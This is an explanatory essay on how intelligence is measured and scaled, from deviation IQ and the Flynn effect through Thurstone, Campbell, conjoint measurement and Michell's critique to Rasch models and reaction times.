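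Suppose a publisher gives a 40-question test to a norm group of people in their late twenties. A new test-taker of that age has a raw score of 35 correct answers, and the publisher finds that 84% of the norm group scored lower. On a normal curve, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped, a person with 84% of the population below them is one standard deviation above the average. This distance, measured in standard deviations, is the z-score. Here z = 1, so the IQ is 100 + 15z = 115.

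With some invented results for the norm group, the same calculation gives:

| Correct answers (of 40) | Share of the norm group below | z | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 30 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 35 | 84% | 1 | 115 |
| 37 | 97.7% | 2 | 130 |

A person needs eight more correct answers to go from an IQ of 85 to 100, but only two more to go from 115 to 130. The steps in the last column are equal because the publisher used the normal curve to space them.

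Gamez's *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* describes a shorter method, which uses the average and standard deviation of the norm group's raw scores and counts 15 points for each standard deviation a person's score is above or below the average. The two methods agree if the raw scores already form a normal curve. Real tests combine several subtests, but the principle is the same.

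Gamez calls IQ a "population derived measure" that doesn't correspond to a property of a particular individual. Wechsler's scores also depend on the test-taker's age group. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old give identical answers, the 70-year-old will usually get the higher IQ, because 70-year-olds do worse on average on many of the tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016) points out in *AI Evaluation* that a question's difficulty depends on the population too, because test-makers calculate it from the percentage of people who answer correctly, not from the question itself.

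### What the formula fixes in advance

The average IQ was a convention even under the old quotient, since Terman had moved tasks between ages until the typical child scored 100. But he could still discover the spread and shape of the scores. Among 905 schoolchildren, 34% had IQs between 96 and 105, about half a percent were above 135, and the distribution was nearly symmetrical. Deviation scoring fixes the average, spread and shape before anyone takes the test. About 2.3% of the norm group will have an IQ above 130 at every age, however much people of that age actually differ.

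The number of IQ points in one standard deviation depends on the test's publisher. A person two standard deviations above the average had an IQ of 130 on Wechsler's scale and 132 on the 1960 Stanford-Binet.

The bell shape matters most when asking whether equal steps in IQ are equal steps in ability. Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, accepts that an IQ of 140 isn't twice an IQ of 70, because an IQ of 0 doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. But Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, argues that IQ is an interval scale, meaning that the step from 80 to 90 equals the step from 110 to 120.

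Equal differences in IQ represent equal differences in ability if ability is normally distributed. But test publishers assume that it is when they calculate the scores, so the shape of the scores is not evidence for it. If ability were instead distributed more like income, with a long upper tail, the people who now score 100, 115 and 130 might belong at 100, 150 and 225. The second gap would then be 50% larger than the first, though their ranks and their answers would be the same as before.

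### When the norm group changes

An IQ of 100 means average for the norm group, so the same performance can give a different IQ when the norm group changes. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, examined 73 studies in which the same people had taken two tests with norms from different years. They tended to score higher on the test with the older norms, because the earlier norm groups had done less well. Flynn calculated that Americans' average performance rose by 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Psychologists now call this the Flynn effect.

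Someone whose performance was average in 1978 therefore had an IQ of 100 by that year's norms and about 114 by the norms of 1932. Someone who was average in 1932 would get 86 by the norms of 1978, a score that about 82% of people exceed. This matters in practice because a score of about 70 is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability. At Flynn's rate, a person who scores 72 on twenty-year-old norms would score 66 on new ones. In the United States, lawyers in death-penalty cases have argued over correcting scores for outdated norms.

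Some of the clearest evidence of rising scores comes from the Netherlands, where the army gave the same test of 40 visual puzzles to nearly all young men for decades. In 1952 about 31% answered more than about 24 correctly, and by the early 1980s about 82% did. On a normal curve, this is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 IQ points. Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen by so much, since he saw no sign of the cultural flowering one would expect. The counts of correct answers at least show that something changed, but if the army had calculated each year's IQs from that year's recruits, the average would have been 100 every time.

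### An engine scored like a person

The same formula can turn engine power into a deviation score. Take an engine of 100 horsepower, or 74,570 watts, and let working horses be the norm group. Suppose that they deliver 746 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 75 watts. (The spread is invented.) The engine's z-score is (74,570 − 746)/75, or about 984, and its "IQ" is

100 + 15 × 984.3 ≈ 14,865.

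If the horses' power varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 150 watts, the engine's score would fall by half, to about 7,482, even though the engine would still do the work of 100 average horses.

The zero point also changes with the spread. With the smaller spread, a score of 0 corresponds to 246 watts, so a motor of a third of a horsepower would score about zero even though it can lift things. With the larger spread, it corresponds to minus 254 watts. Scores also fall when the average rises, as in the Flynn effect. If breeders raise the average horse's power by 75 watts and the spread stays at 75, a one-horsepower engine's score drops from 100 to 85.

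All these figures come from the shorter method, which uses an average and a standard deviation. Ranks can't give the engine a score, because it outperforms 100% of the horses and no point on a normal curve has the whole population below it. A 20-horsepower engine also outperforms every horse, so ranks can't separate the two engines, although one has five times the power of the other.

### Where the scale runs out of people

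Publishers extrapolate the highest IQ scores from more ordinary ones because they test too few people to observe such rare performances. For the 2008 edition of Wechsler's adult test, the publisher tested 2,200 Americans in 13 age groups, with at most 200 people in each. A performance that only one person in 200 can match is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 139. The published scores go up to 160, a level that only about one person in 32,000 reaches on a normal curve.

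The largest possible norm group is everyone alive. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the highest-ranked person is one in 8.2 billion, which on a normal curve is about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 195. An IQ of 200 would be the top score among about 76 billion people, roughly nine times the world's population. Above 195, the scale doesn't correspond to any living person's rank, so a higher score for a person or an AI system reflects only how far somebody has extended the curve.

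This limit comes from the number of people and the publisher's choice of standard deviation, not from how intelligent anyone can be. If the world had only a million people, the same calculation would give a top score of 171. With today's population and the standard deviation of 16 used in the 1960 Stanford-Binet, the top score would be 201.

### What deviation scores do well

IQ is still useful, because its users mostly wanted to rank people. Binet and Simon's work was about school places, and in 1907 they published a guide to admitting children to special classes, according to the French history site DicoPolHiS. A school with twenty such places needs to know which twenty children need them most, not how much intelligence any of them has.

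The rankings also predict educational and career outcomes. Gamez notes that high scorers are more likely to earn advanced degrees and to work in fields such as science, and considers the tests an effective way to sift large numbers of applicants. A correlation measures the strength of such a relationship, and is 0 if the scores don't help with prediction and 1 if they predict perfectly along a straight line. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples of pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades.

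The correlation with job performance is less certain. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated it at 0.51 in 1998, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Even at 0.31, a test can help an employer choose among hundreds of applicants, but it leaves most of the differences between workers unexplained. Stern had already warned that IQ was better for ruling out schools and professions that would be too demanding for someone than for identifying the one that would suit them.

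This kind of prediction doesn't require a true zero. The correlation between IQ and grades stays the same if we add 50 points to everyone's IQ or double everyone's distance from the average. The success of IQ tests in schools and workplaces therefore didn't help the psychologists who began looking for a true zero in the 1920s.

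## The search for a zero of intelligence and the dispute over quantity, 1925–2008

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure mental growth in units that stay the same size from one age to the next. Years of mental age vary in size, and the spread of scores within an age group also changes with age. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), Thurstone objected that designers of school tests used a measure of this spread as their unit. His own method, absolute scaling, places children of different ages on a single scale.

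### One scale for several ages

Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925) explains the method with data from Cyril Burt, who had given Binet's questions to 3,000 London schoolchildren. Thurstone assumed that ability follows a normal curve at each age. The curves for two ages may differ in average and spread, and one can work out both from the questions the two groups have in common.

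For example, 39.1% of the seven-year-olds answered question 40 correctly. On a normal curve, 39.1% of people are more than 0.28 standard deviations above the average, so the question lies 0.28 standard deviations above the average seven-year-old. Among the eight-year-olds 68.2% answered correctly, which puts the same question 0.47 standard deviations below their average. If M is a group's average on the common scale and σ its standard deviation, then

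M₇ + 0.28σ₇ = M₈ − 0.47σ₈.

Finding the unknowns takes more than one question, and every question that some children of each age pass and others fail gives another equation. If we plot each question's position among the seven-year-olds against its position among the eight-year-olds, the points should form a straight line. The slope gives the ratio of the two spreads, and where the line crosses the axis gives the distance between the averages.

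Thurstone set the average of the three-year-olds at 0 and their standard deviation at 1, then worked upwards one age at a time. The average seven-year-old came out at 4.06, with a standard deviation of 1.33, and the average eight-year-old at 4.88, with a standard deviation of 1.50. The seven-year-olds' answers placed question 40 at 4.43 and the eight-year-olds' placed it at 4.17, so Thurstone took the midpoint, 4.3.

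The method corrects a distortion in counting right answers. Twelve of Burt's questions suit the average child between five and six, but only four suit the average child between six and seven. A child whose intelligence grows steadily would therefore gain many right answers in one year and few in the next. On Thurstone's scale, children's intelligence grew nearly as fast at 14 as at 9. He concluded that intelligence doesn't stop growing in the middle teens, and that earlier testers had thought it did because their tests ran out of hard questions.

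He could also check his assumption that ability was normally distributed at each age. The publisher of an IQ test cannot do this when it fits one norm group to a normal curve. He reasoned that the plotted line would bend if the assumption were false at some age. For every pair of neighbouring ages, the two sets of positions had a correlation above 0.97. That is weaker evidence of a straight line than it sounds, because the whole numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, and a plot of those is clearly curved.

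Even perfectly straight lines would show only that some scale exists on which every age group is normally distributed. If we replace each value x on that scale with eˣ, the same children still pass the same questions, but the groups are no longer normally distributed and the gaps between them have changed. We can't tell from the answers alone which version has equal steps of ability.

### Where the differences between children vanish

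Thurstone had put his zero at the average three-year-old for convenience. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928), he announced a discovery about the variability of intelligence that would locate its real zero. In Burt's data, older children had a higher average and a wider spread, nearly twice as wide at 14 as at three. If the pattern continues at younger ages, the spread eventually shrinks to nothing, and Thurstone took that point as absolute zero. Using several American tests, including the National Intelligence Tests and the Otis scale, he claimed to have found the true curve of mental growth and the age at which test intelligence begins.

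If nobody can have less than no intelligence, then everyone in a group that averages zero must have none, so the group has no spread. But a group with no spread can have an average above zero. Identical 10-horsepower engines have no spread in power, and each still delivers 10 horsepower. Children might likewise all start from the same level of ability, above zero.

The extrapolation also assumes that the pattern continues in a straight line below the youngest children tested. We can see how much depends on this by drawing lines through pairs of age groups from the 1925 paper:

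| Ages used to draw the line | Where the spread reaches zero | Average eight-year-old's ability, as a multiple of the average three-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | −12.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 8 | −9.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 and 8 | −2.6 | 2.9 |

A line through many age groups would be steadier than these, but the ratios would still depend on where it reached zero. In the last row, the zero is at −2.6. Because a normal curve has no lower limit, about one three-year-old in 200 would then have negative intelligence.

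But if the line is perfectly straight, every group's spread is proportional to its average distance from Thurstone's zero, and we can take the logarithm of each child's distance from that zero. On the new scale, all ages have roughly the same spread, and Thurstone's zero has disappeared, because the logarithm falls without limit as the distance approaches zero. Thomson's two temperature scales differed in the same way. With the zero at −9.8, the curve for each age would be only slightly lopsided on the logarithmic scale, so we would need very good data to tell the two scales apart by the shape of their curves.

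Thomson and Joule could connect their choice of scale to heat and work, but Thurstone had only the assumption that children's abilities are normally distributed. His scale, and the zero he found on it, therefore still depended on a population.

### Campbell's demand for addition

In 1932, the British Association set up a committee on sensation that included both physicists and psychologists. The physicist Norman Campbell supplied the strictest account of what measurement requires. Reese (1943) sets out that account and the objections to it in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*.

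Campbell's first law is that the things to be measured must have a consistent order, including a consistent relation of equality. If two things are equal, anything greater than one must also be greater than the other. Hardness, defined by which mineral scratches which, fails even this first law. In some pairs of minerals, neither can scratch the other, yet only one can scratch a third, so Campbell denied that hardness in this sense is a magnitude.

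His second law requires a way of combining things that works like addition. Combining two things must give more than either alone, the order must not matter, and equals combined with equals must give equals. Only experiment can show whether a given operation meets these conditions. For example, electrical resistances add when connected in series but not in parallel. The law also leads to a definition of zero that doesn't depend on a population. An object has none of a quantity if adding it to another object makes no difference to that quantity. Thurstone's zero can't be tested this way, because nobody has an operation for adding one child's intelligence to another's.

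Campbell did accept indirect measurement, such as that of density. Pouring together two liquids of the same density doesn't make a denser one, but mass and volume both add, and dividing mass by volume ranks liquids in the same order as seeing which floats on which. J. Guild, the physicist who took the hardest line, said temperature isn't measurable "in the true sense of the term", though he allowed that it is measurable in a broad sense once people have defined a scale. He thought calling the psychologists' procedures measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse".

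R. J. Bartlett, one of the committee's psychologists, put the disagreement as a conditional: if all measurement must obey Campbell's laws, and if only physically joining equal things satisfies the second law, then sensations can't be measured. Reese disputed the second condition, arguing that Campbell's laws don't mention physical joining and that one can add a group of objects in New York to a group in London without moving either. He suspected that physicists had made a common feature of their own methods a requirement for everyone. But he conceded that finding any operation of addition was the greatest obstacle to measurement in psychology, and he cited several writers who had raised the same objection to mental tests.

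Stevens had a personal interest in the outcome because the committee had criticised his scale of loudness. In his 1946 paper he defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under this definition a psychologist can measure without an operation of addition and only has to identify which type of scale the rule produces.

The definition is so broad that giving each child the number of letters in their surname would count as measurement. Stevens's scale types were supposed to supply the missing rigor, but Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychologists applied them backwards. They routinely rescaled test scores by multiplying them and adding constants, and inferred from this that the scores formed an interval scale. In his view, the structure of the attribute determines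 which rescalings are harmless, so psychologists must first find out what that structure is.

### Equal steps without addition

Luce and Tukey's method of 1964, known as conjoint measurement, offers a way to find out. Unlike Stevens's definition, it makes demands that data can fail to meet. Suppose that three pupils each try many easy, medium and hard tasks, and succeed this often (the numbers are invented):

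| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Ben | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Cleo | 85% | 75% | 65% |

The method uses only the order of the nine percentages.

The first requirement is single cancellation. If one pupil does better than another on one kind of task, they must do better on every other kind. If one kind of task is harder than another for one pupil, it must be harder for every pupil. The table meets both conditions, so the pupils and the tasks can each be put in a consistent order, but this doesn't yet show that ability is a quantity.

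Double cancellation goes further, by comparing an abler pupil on a harder task with a less able pupil on an easier one. Cleo does better on medium tasks than Ben does on easy ones (75% to 70%), so her advantage over him outweighs the difference between easy and medium. Ben does better on hard tasks than Ana does on medium ones (45% to 40%), so his advantage over her outweighs the difference between medium and hard. If ability and difficulty are quantities, and success depends on subtracting one from the other, then Cleo's whole advantage over Ana must outweigh the whole difference between easy and hard. With a, b and c for the pupils' abilities and e, m and h for the difficulties, the argument is:

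c − m > b − e

b − h > a − m

Adding the two lines, b and m cancel, which leaves c − h > a − e.

So Cleo should do better on hard tasks than Ana does on easy ones, and she does, scoring 65% to Ana's 60%. If Cleo had scored only 50% on hard tasks, the pupils and the tasks would have kept the same order and single cancellation would still have held, but no set of abilities and difficulties could have reproduced the table by subtraction.

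The table also gives some information about the size of the gaps between pupils. Ana does better on easy tasks than Ben does on medium ones (60% to 55%), so the difference in difficulty between easy and medium tasks is larger than the gap in ability between Ana and Ben. We already know that this difference is smaller than the gap between Ben and Cleo, so Ben and Cleo are further apart than Ana and Ben. We can conclude this without adding one pupil's ability to another's, because we compared both gaps with the same difference in difficulty. Abilities of 0, 3 and 8 and difficulties of 0, 4 and 6 reproduce the whole order, and so do many other sets of numbers. With more pupils and more kinds of task, fewer sets would fit.

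Even ideal data would not give ability a zero, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences the same. Dividing ability by difficulty instead of subtracting avoids this problem, but it makes the ratios arbitrary. We can replace each value x in the last paragraph with 2ˣ, which makes Ben 8 times as able as Ana, or with 3ˣ, which makes him 27 times as able. Both versions give the same nine results in the same order. Conjoint measurement can test whether steps in ability are equal in the sense that they make up for equal steps in difficulty, but it can't show that one person has twice the ability of another.

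It is also hard to apply to real answers, which involve luck. If Cleo and Ana had each tried 100 tasks of the relevant kind, the 5-point difference between 65% and 60% would have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily reverse it. They would each need to try about 750 tasks before the difference was twice its standard error. Larger tables also require triple cancellation and higher conditions. There are infinitely many of these conditions, and a finite set of data can test only a finite number of them.

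### Michell's charge and the reply

By the end of the century few psychologists had used the method for mental tests. In 2000 Michell called psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a "pathological science" because its practitioners accept that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and disguise the fact that they haven't. He thought nobody knew whether abilities are quantities, and he objected that psychologists talked as if they knew. He blamed psychologists' wish to make their field look like physics, and later also the competition for research money after the Second World War.

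Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) conceded part of this in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus an error, and defines the true score as the average a person would get by taking the same test repeatedly, with no attempt affecting later ones. Nobody can take a test that way, so no result could contradict the theory. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also agreed that many researchers simply add up the answers and call the total a measurement.

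But Borsboom and Mellenbergh denied that the charge applies to item response theory (IRT), which calls the ability behind the answers a latent trait. Researchers regularly test IRT models and reject those that fit the answers badly. Each test covers several assumptions at once, including that only one trait is at work, that the curve linking ability to success has the right shape, and that the trait is a quantity. When a model fails, it can be hard to tell which assumption was wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that scientists in any field never test a hypothesis in isolation.

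They also rejected the idea that cancellation defines measurement. Conjoint measurement in its original form makes no allowance for error. Adding chance to it produces certain IRT models, including the Rasch model, which many psychometricians regard as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement. A trait could also be a quantity and still fail the cancellation tests. For example, if the brightest pupils tend to give a subtler answer than the one marked correct, a question might be harder than another for them but easier for everyone else. This would violate single cancellation because of a peculiarity of the question, so it wouldn't be evidence that intelligence isn't a quantity. This seems right, and a failed test therefore counts against a particular combination of trait and questions.

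### Michell's rejoinder

Michell answered the same year in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004). He argued that claims to measure with IRT depend entirely on the assumed form of the errors, which he considered the weakest part of the models. In 2008 he developed this into two objections.

Test-makers usually start with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit the model badly. Michell points out that with enough effort they can assemble a test that fits any model this way, so a good fit shows that they selected well but is little evidence about the trait. When a model does fail, researchers tend to question the number of traits or the shape of the curve, and rarely ask whether the trait is a quantity at all.

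His other objection is a paradox about error. If testers could remove every outside influence on the answers, such as distraction and lucky guesses, each person would pass every question up to their level and fail every question beyond it. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, and it gives the order of the people and the questions but no distances between them. Better conditions make measurements more precise in other sciences, but here they would remove the equal steps. Michell compares this with an astronomer who seems to see planets around a star through a haze and finds none when the haze clears.

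The paradox is less damaging if the variation belongs to the ability itself. A darts player's skill is largely a matter of how little the throws scatter, and scatter is a distance in millimetres with a true zero. Removing the scatter would also remove the differences in skill. One can estimate the scatter from how often the player hits the bullseye because geometry connects the two. IRT researchers instead typically assume a normal or a logistic curve, and they can't determine from psychological theory which curve is correct.

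The choice of curve matters because a model's fit to the data can't show which curve is right. If we stretch part of the ability scale and change the curves to match, the model predicts the same chance of success for every person on every question. A good fit can therefore support a model's predictions without showing that equal steps on its scale are equal differences in ability. Michell is right about this, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh had themselves said that IRT offers no direct test of quantity. They were also right that IRT researchers test their models against evidence, so "pathological" is too strong a word for their work. Hood (2013) also rejects the word, and finds no disregard for evidence in how psychometricians choose between models or estimate ability.

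Michell described what better evidence would look like. If we know only that four lengths rank in the order 6, 5, 3, 2, we can tell that the ratio 6:2 is larger than 5:3, because its first term is larger and its second term is smaller, but we can't tell from the order alone whether 6:3 is larger than 5:2. Michell calculated that exactly half of all comparisons between ratios are of the second kind, and only these can distinguish a quantity from a ranking. In a mental test, the equivalent is comparing an abler person on a harder question with a less able person on an easier one, as with Cleo and Ana. He wrote that by 2008 researchers had worked out what tests using these comparisons require only for double and triple cancellation.

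Michell regarded even these tests as second best without a psychological theory behind them. Theories such as Jean Piaget's account of child development can explain why one question is harder than another, but none explains what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who admitted in 2006 that for latent traits "there is no natural metric" and that it is hard to see how most of them could get one. Embretson defended IRT on practical grounds, because when answers fit the Rasch model, a given interval between two people means the same difference in their log-odds of success wherever they are on the scale. Michell accepted that this can be useful, but did not think it was a reason to believe the trait itself comes in equal steps.

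## Rasch scales and reaction times as candidate units, 1960–2006

The Rasch model, which Embretson defended for its equal intervals, also has a form that uses ratios. Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, wanted to know how much pupils had gained from special reading classes. The pupils took harder tests as they improved, so he couldn't compare their scores directly. In *On Specific Objectivity* he recalls hoping to describe each pupil's reading ability by a positive number "defined as regularly as the measurement of a length". He published his solution in a 1960 book.

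### Twice the odds on every question

In Rasch's model each person has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Both are positive numbers, and

odds of success = ability / difficulty.

Odds of 2:1 mean two successes for every failure, or a 67% chance of success. Suppose Ida has an ability of 4 and Otto has an ability of 2:

| Difficulty of the question | Ida's odds (chance) | Otto's odds (chance) |
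|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20:1 (95%) | 10:1 (91%) |
| 2 | 2:1 (67%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| 8 | 1:2 (33%) | 1:4 (20%) |

Ida has twice Otto's odds of success on every question, so in this sense she has twice his ability. A single question can set the unit. *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria* defines a person's ability as their odds of success on a chosen standard question, so an ability of 4 means odds of 4:1 on that question.

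We can estimate the ratio of two abilities without knowing how difficult the questions are. If d is the difficulty of a question, the chance that only Ida succeeds, divided by the chance that only Otto does, is

[4/(4 + d) × d/(2 + d)] / [d/(4 + d) × 2/(2 + d)] = 4/2.

In Rasch's model, the difficulty of the questions cancels out when we compare two people. If Ida correctly answers 40 questions that Otto misses, and Otto correctly answers 20 that Ida misses, we estimate that she is twice as able, whether the questions were easy or hard. Adding ten very easy questions that both answer correctly would change the ratio of their raw scores but not this estimate. Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". He needed it to compare pupils who took different tests, and it requires no norm group.

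The model also passes Stevens's check, as long as the formula stays fixed. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 leaves the odds unchanged, but adding 10 to each changes them. Zero ability means no chance of success on any question, however easy. *Rasch Model derived from Ratio-Scale Counts* goes further and treats a test score of zero as, to a first approximation, an "absolute zero" of ability. This seems wrong, because someone who fails twenty hard questions may pass an easier one. In practice, Rasch scaling gives no ability estimate for someone who gets every question wrong.

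### Logarithms and slopes

Psychologists usually take the logarithm of both sides:

ln(odds) = ln(ability) − ln(difficulty).

The unit on this scale is the logit. Ida is now at 1.39 and Otto at 0.69, and a gap of 0.69 logits means twice the odds anywhere on the scale. But adding 5 to every ability and difficulty no longer changes any prediction, so the ratio of 1.39 to 0.69 has no meaning. Winsteps' *Ratio scale of measures*, a help page for users of Rasch software, explains that calling one person twice as good as another requires first choosing a reference point, like sea level for the height of mountains.

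The same model therefore gives a ratio scale in one form and an interval scale in the other, much as Thomson's two temperature scales did. Rasch used both, as *What is a Ratio Scale?* points out, and switched to logarithms whenever convenient.

In the logarithmic form, the link function is the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. Rasch's model uses the logistic curve, on which a gap of 0 gives 50%, 0.69 gives 67% and 1.39 gives 80%. Real questions often have steeper or flatter curves than this. A question with a steep curve discriminates sharply, because people slightly above its difficulty nearly always succeed and people slightly below it nearly always fail. Many IRT models therefore give each question its own slope, a:

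odds of success = (ability / difficulty)ᵃ.

On a question with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, Ida's odds of answering correctly are 4:1 and Otto's are 1:1. If the slope is ½, hers are 1.4:1 and his are still 1:1. She has twice his odds on every question only if all the slopes are 1.

Slopes also make the ratios of abilities arbitrary. If we square every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, all the odds stay the same, but Ida's ability goes from twice Otto's to four times his. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) gives the logarithmic version for a model with both slopes and guessing. There, we can multiply all abilities and difficulties by a constant if we divide all slopes by it.

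Guessing causes a different problem. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a pure guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so nobody's odds of success need be worse than 1 to 3. On a very hard question, Ida and Otto would both be guessing, so Ida would lose her advantage.

Test-makers can select questions that have equal slopes and little guessing, but the ratio of two people's abilities still depends on the slope those questions share. *The Length of a Logit* gives the example of judges who rate performances. The more consistent the judges are, the more logits separate the same two levels of performance. Likewise, two reading tests could each fit the Rasch model perfectly while the second discriminates twice as sharply as the first. Ida would have twice Otto's odds on the first test and four times his odds on the second, and the model gives no reason to trust one ratio over the other.

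### Parolees and recruits

Real answers do not necessarily fit the model. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) examined two data sets using both Rasch scaling and the cancellation tests of conjoint measurement.

The first set came from 490 people released from American prisons. The parole board scored them on nine yes-or-no items, such as whether they had finished high school and whether they had a history of drug use. The "ability" being measured was completing parole without violations. The second set, from Rasch's own book, contained the answers of 1,094 Danish army recruits to part of an intelligence test.

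Nobody can meet the same question many times as if it were new, so Perline and colleagues grouped people by total score and used the share of each group that passed each question. A computer program then searched for the order-preserving transformation of these shares that brought each one closest to the sum of a number for the group and a number for the question. "Stress" measures the remaining misfit and is 0% for a perfect fit.

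| | Parole data | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Violations of double cancellation, in the more demanding direction | 24% | 11% |

The program's designer had suggested in related work that a stress of 20% already indicates a poor fit, so the parole data failed by that standard. Their overall fit was acceptable on a standard Rasch statistic, but a more specific check showed that six of the nine items didn't keep the same difficulty for low and high scorers. This supports Michell's warning that a good fit may be weak evidence.

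The recruits' answers fitted better than the parole data, but their violation rate was still 11%. To show how badly the parole data fitted, Perline and colleagues cited experiments on loudness with violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. The recruits' rate is more than four times the top of that range. Chance probably explains some of this gap, since the two highest-scoring groups had only 17 and 10 recruits.

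The abilities from the computer search correlated at least 0.99 with the Rasch estimates in both sets. The search hadn't assumed a logistic curve, so this is some evidence that log-odds are a good scale for adding ability and difficulty. But Perline and colleagues claimed only an interval scale, with a common unit for people and questions. Like any result from conjoint measurement, this doesn't establish whether Ida is twice or four times as able as Otto.

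### Squaring every ability

A defender of the ratio form could insist on Rasch's formula, with every slope fixed at 1. But the formula includes a choice of link function, and other choices fit the same answers equally well. Suppose we square all the numbers, so that Ida has an ability of 16 and Otto 4, and the questions of difficulty 2 and 8 become 4 and 64. We then change the formula to

odds of success = √(ability / difficulty).

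On the easier question, Ida's odds are √(16/4) = 2 and Otto's are √(4/4) = 1. On the harder one, they are ½ and ¼. These are the same odds we started with, but Ida now has four times Otto's ability. If we instead cube the original numbers and use a cube root, the odds are again the same, but she has eight times his ability.

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, showed that the choice of scale affects what researchers find in real data. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), he fitted logistic curves to six sets of test data, and in all six the harder questions tended to have steeper curves. Lord could remove this pattern by stretching the ability scale, without changing anyone's answers, so the pattern does not by itself show that hard questions separate people more sharply than easy ones.

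Even link functions that make different predictions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose we replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and Ida and Otto again have chances of 67% and 50% on the same question. On a question where Otto has a 20% chance, the logistic curve gives Ida 33% and the normal curve gives her 34%. The curves differ noticeably only on very hard or very easy questions. Where Otto has a 1% chance, the logistic curve gives Ida 2.0% and the normal curve gives her 2.9%, which is about three times Otto's odds. To decide between the curves, we would need very many attempts at questions that almost nobody can answer.

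Engineers could square the watt too and rewrite every formula in physics to match, but they have a reason to keep the ordinary scale. Two one-horsepower engines working together can lift as much as one two-horsepower engine, so power adds on the ordinary scale but not on the squared one.

Abilities on Rasch's scale don't add in this way. Suppose two people with Otto's ability of 2 try each question independently, and the pair succeeds if either does. On the question of difficulty 2, both fail a quarter of the time, so the pair's odds of success are 3:1, the same as for one person with an ability of 6. On the question of difficulty 8, the pair's odds are 9:16, the same as for one person with an ability of 4.5. No single number describes the pair's ability, and neither value equals 4, the sum of the two people's abilities.

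Lord's objection does not affect the claim that Ida has twice Otto's odds of answering these questions correctly. Odds have a true zero, and the ratio of her odds to his is the same however we number the abilities. But inferring "twice the ability" from "twice the odds" depends on a formula somebody chose.

### Jensen's case for milliseconds

The psychologist Arthur Jensen looked for a ratio scale outside test questions. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), he argued for mental chronometry, which measures how long people take to process information. The tasks are so simple that most people respond within a second or two, for example by pressing a button when a light comes on. Jensen thought that nearly all research in the behavioural sciences relied on ordinal scales, and that reaction times let psychologists "jump up" to a true ratio scale.

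As a measure of time, a reaction time meets all four conditions for a unit. The second is defined by the vibrations of caesium atoms, zero milliseconds means no time, equal differences in milliseconds are equal differences in duration, and good clocks give the same reading.

Timing reactions is an older method than intelligence testing. In 1850 the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of nerve signals in frogs. Immanuel Kant had believed that nerves conduct instantly and that the mind could never be measured. Helmholtz also timed how long people took to press a key after a mild stimulus to the toe or the thigh. He divided the extra distance from the toe by the extra time and got a speed of 50 to 100 metres a second.

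In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Frans Donders tried to measure how long a mental process takes. He timed people making a single response to a single signal, then timed them when they had to choose between responses, and subtracted the first time from the second to get the duration of the choice. Critics objected that the times of the stages in a reaction may not simply add together, so the difference may not be the time of any one mental process.

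Jensen argued that reaction times, which have a true zero, allow comparisons that test scores don't. He proposed as a law that differences between individuals grow as tasks become more complex, and checked it by comparing the spread of people's reaction times with the average time. The same calculation is pointless for IQ, where the spread is 15% of the average because the publisher chose both numbers.

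He also pointed out that reaction times are related to intelligence and to the biology of the brain. In one large study he cited, simple reaction-time tasks predicted age at death better than IQ did, and IQ was no longer significantly related to longevity once the researchers controlled for reaction time.

### How closely speed follows test scores

Ian Deary and his colleagues measured the relationship between intelligence and the time people take to decide in ordinary adults. Earlier studies had found an average correlation of only −0.22, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The correlation is negative because people with higher intelligence scores take less time. Many of the earlier studies used students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this weakens the correlation.

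Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, tested 900 people aged about 56 from the area around Glasgow. Intelligence correlated −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with reaction time when choosing among four responses. The squares of these correlations, about 10% and 24%, are the shares of variation that intelligence has in common with each measure.

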